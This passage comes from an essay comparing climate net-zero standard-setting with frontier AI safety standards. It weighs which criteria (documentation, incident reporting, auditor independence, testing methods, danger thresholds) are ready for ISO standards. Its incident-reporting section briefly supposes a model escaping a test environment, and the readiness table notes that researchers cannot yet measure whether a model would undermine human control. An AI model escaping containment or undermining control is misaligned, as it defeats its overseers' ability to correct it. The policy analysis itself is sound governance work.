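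Mueller and Yoo answer that no part of the industry can easily dominate, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build on their models want different things. This is a good answer for technical formats, where one company's gain is often another's loss, but a weaker one for danger thresholds, because chipmakers and cloud providers also lose sales if a developer has to stop training. Mueller and Yoo's proposal that standards bodies require consensus within each group of stakeholders would help more, because industry couldn't then outvote everyone else.

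Some AI developers used to stay out of standards work. Cihon found that of the leading AI organizations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the US committee in 2019, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees still described OpenAI as largely absent. That is changing, and Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* lists an AI Standards Lead at OpenAI among the speakers on a panel on global AI standards, alongside staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their knowledge will improve the text of the standards, but campaign groups and governments will need to send people too.

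Keeping the criteria out of ISO wouldn't prevent them from being weakened. SBTi loosened some of its rules to keep companies from leaving, and AI developers have loosened their own without a standards committee. Regulators have a mixed record. The EU was stricter than ISO on offset-based product claims, but it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

### How far the climate precedent applies

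The net-zero precedent is most useful for questions about institutions, because conflicts of interest work in much the same way whether the subject is carbon emissions or dangerous AI capabilities. It is less useful for deciding what the criteria should contain.

Climate criteria have a common unit and a global budget, so ISO can start from 600 billion tonnes of CO2 and work down to one company's share. AI risk has no such unit or budget. Christoph proposes computing power as the unit because cloud providers already meter it, but he admits that "Compute is not harm". If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a fixed cap on computing power would allow 27 times as much effective training after three years. Christoph's permits also depend on judging how safe each developer is, which nobody can yet measure. Even a good unit would not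 settle how large each share should be. Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Science-based targets miss the mark* that companies and countries have used generic "science-based" targets to justify unfairly small efforts.

Net-zero criteria also serve far more companies. SBTi has validated over 12,000, while the Frontier Model Forum counts just over a dozen leading developers with published frameworks. A formal standard saves buyers and officials from judging thousands of companies one by one, but the EU's AI Office can read a dozen frameworks itself. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, similarly says that a handful of developers may be easier to deal with than billions of emitters. It adds that AI's large benefits make restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels. One drawback of having so few developers is that most people who understand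 frontier models either work for a developer or need its permission to study them.

Secrecy makes outside criticism harder too. Shein's target and emissions data were public, so NewClimate Institute's researchers could show that the validated target allowed the company's emissions to double. Outsiders can't examine METR's estimate for Anthropic in the same way because of the company's redactions. If publishing such evidence would help other developers move faster, a standard can't simply require publication. A regulator can demand the evidence without releasing it, which is the best argument for giving regulators the final say on thresholds.

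The most important difference between net zero and AI safety is how much harm one company can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that advanced models may cause harm that is irreversible, rapid and large in scale. Suppose 14 developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless fifteenth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. If the 14 then adopt a standard that cuts each one's risk by 90% and the fifteenth ignores it, compliance is 93%, but the chance of a catastrophe is still about 11%.

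One huge emitter could dominate a total in the same way, but excess emissions are easier to correct. The furniture maker can make up for an overshoot with deeper cuts or removals, and the ISO draft allows it up to three years to return to its planned path. A developer whose model helps somebody release a pathogen cannot make up for the harm afterwards. High uptake, ISO's great strength, is therefore less valuable in AI unless a law also covers the companies that would rather not take part.

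### What could be standardized now

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is also a good test of whether a criterion is ready for a formal standard. If competent auditors would disagree, putting the criterion into an ISO standard would only hide their disagreement.

| Criterion | Ready? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | An auditor can see whether a record exists and is complete |
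| Incident reporting | Yes | A committee can agree on definitions, deadlines and contents |
| Auditor independence | Yes | ISO already has general rules for checking bodies |
| Testing methods | Partly | Procedures last longer than the tests themselves |
| Danger thresholds | No | Developers lack a common measure and an agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Adequacy of safeguards | No | Researchers can't yet reliably measure whether a model would undermine human control |

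**Documentation.** A standard could require a developer to record which version of a model it tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, who approved the release, and what has changed in its safety framework since the last release. Much of the groundwork exists. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' frameworks with risk management standards. Better records would give METR or a regulator something definite to check, as emissions inventories do for climate auditors, though they would not make a model safe.

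**Incident reporting.** California already requires incident reports. An international standard could make them comparable with reports from other places by defining, for example, whether a model that gets out of a test environment without causing damage counts as an incident. Each company has an interest in learning from the others' failures but would prefer that the others report first, and a common duty to report would solve that problem.

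**Auditor independence.** ISO/IEC 17029 separates advice from checking. A standard for frontier audits could also ban auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, as Anthropic's policy does, and limit what a developer may remove from a published review. Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's October review, but readers shouldn't have to rely on a company choosing not to use one.

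**Testing methods** are a mixed case. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Singapore supports the draft as part of a push for earlier standards. The draft's editor, James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, is also leading preliminary work at ISO and the IEC on the safety of AI models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. ISO could specify how testers work and report their results, and leave the test questions to a body that can replace them within weeks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, already contributes to ISO's work.

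**Danger thresholds** should stay out of formal standards for now. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists the choice of baseline as an open question and says that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits requires public debate. Deciding how much added risk of a biological attack people should accept in return for faster medical research is political. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards bodies, which settle disputes on technical grounds, could handle even the question of what counts as fair.

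A number in a formal standard can also look more solid than it is. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how people came to see the 1.5°C goal as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. METR's estimates for Anthropic fell on both sides of the company's research threshold. An ISO standard with the same threshold would have produced the same uncertainty and been much harder to correct.

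Regulators are better placed to set thresholds, with technical help from the safety institutes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) considers the institutes especially well suited to developing thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the argument that the institutes can write standards faster than ISO and the IEC but may seem less legitimate. The objection about legitimacy is much weaker if the institutes only propose a threshold and an elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, decides.

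ISO could still require every developer to state its thresholds, the evidence it would accept that a model had crossed one, and how the developer would respond. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain, at least to an outside reviewer, which future models it expected to double its rate of progress.
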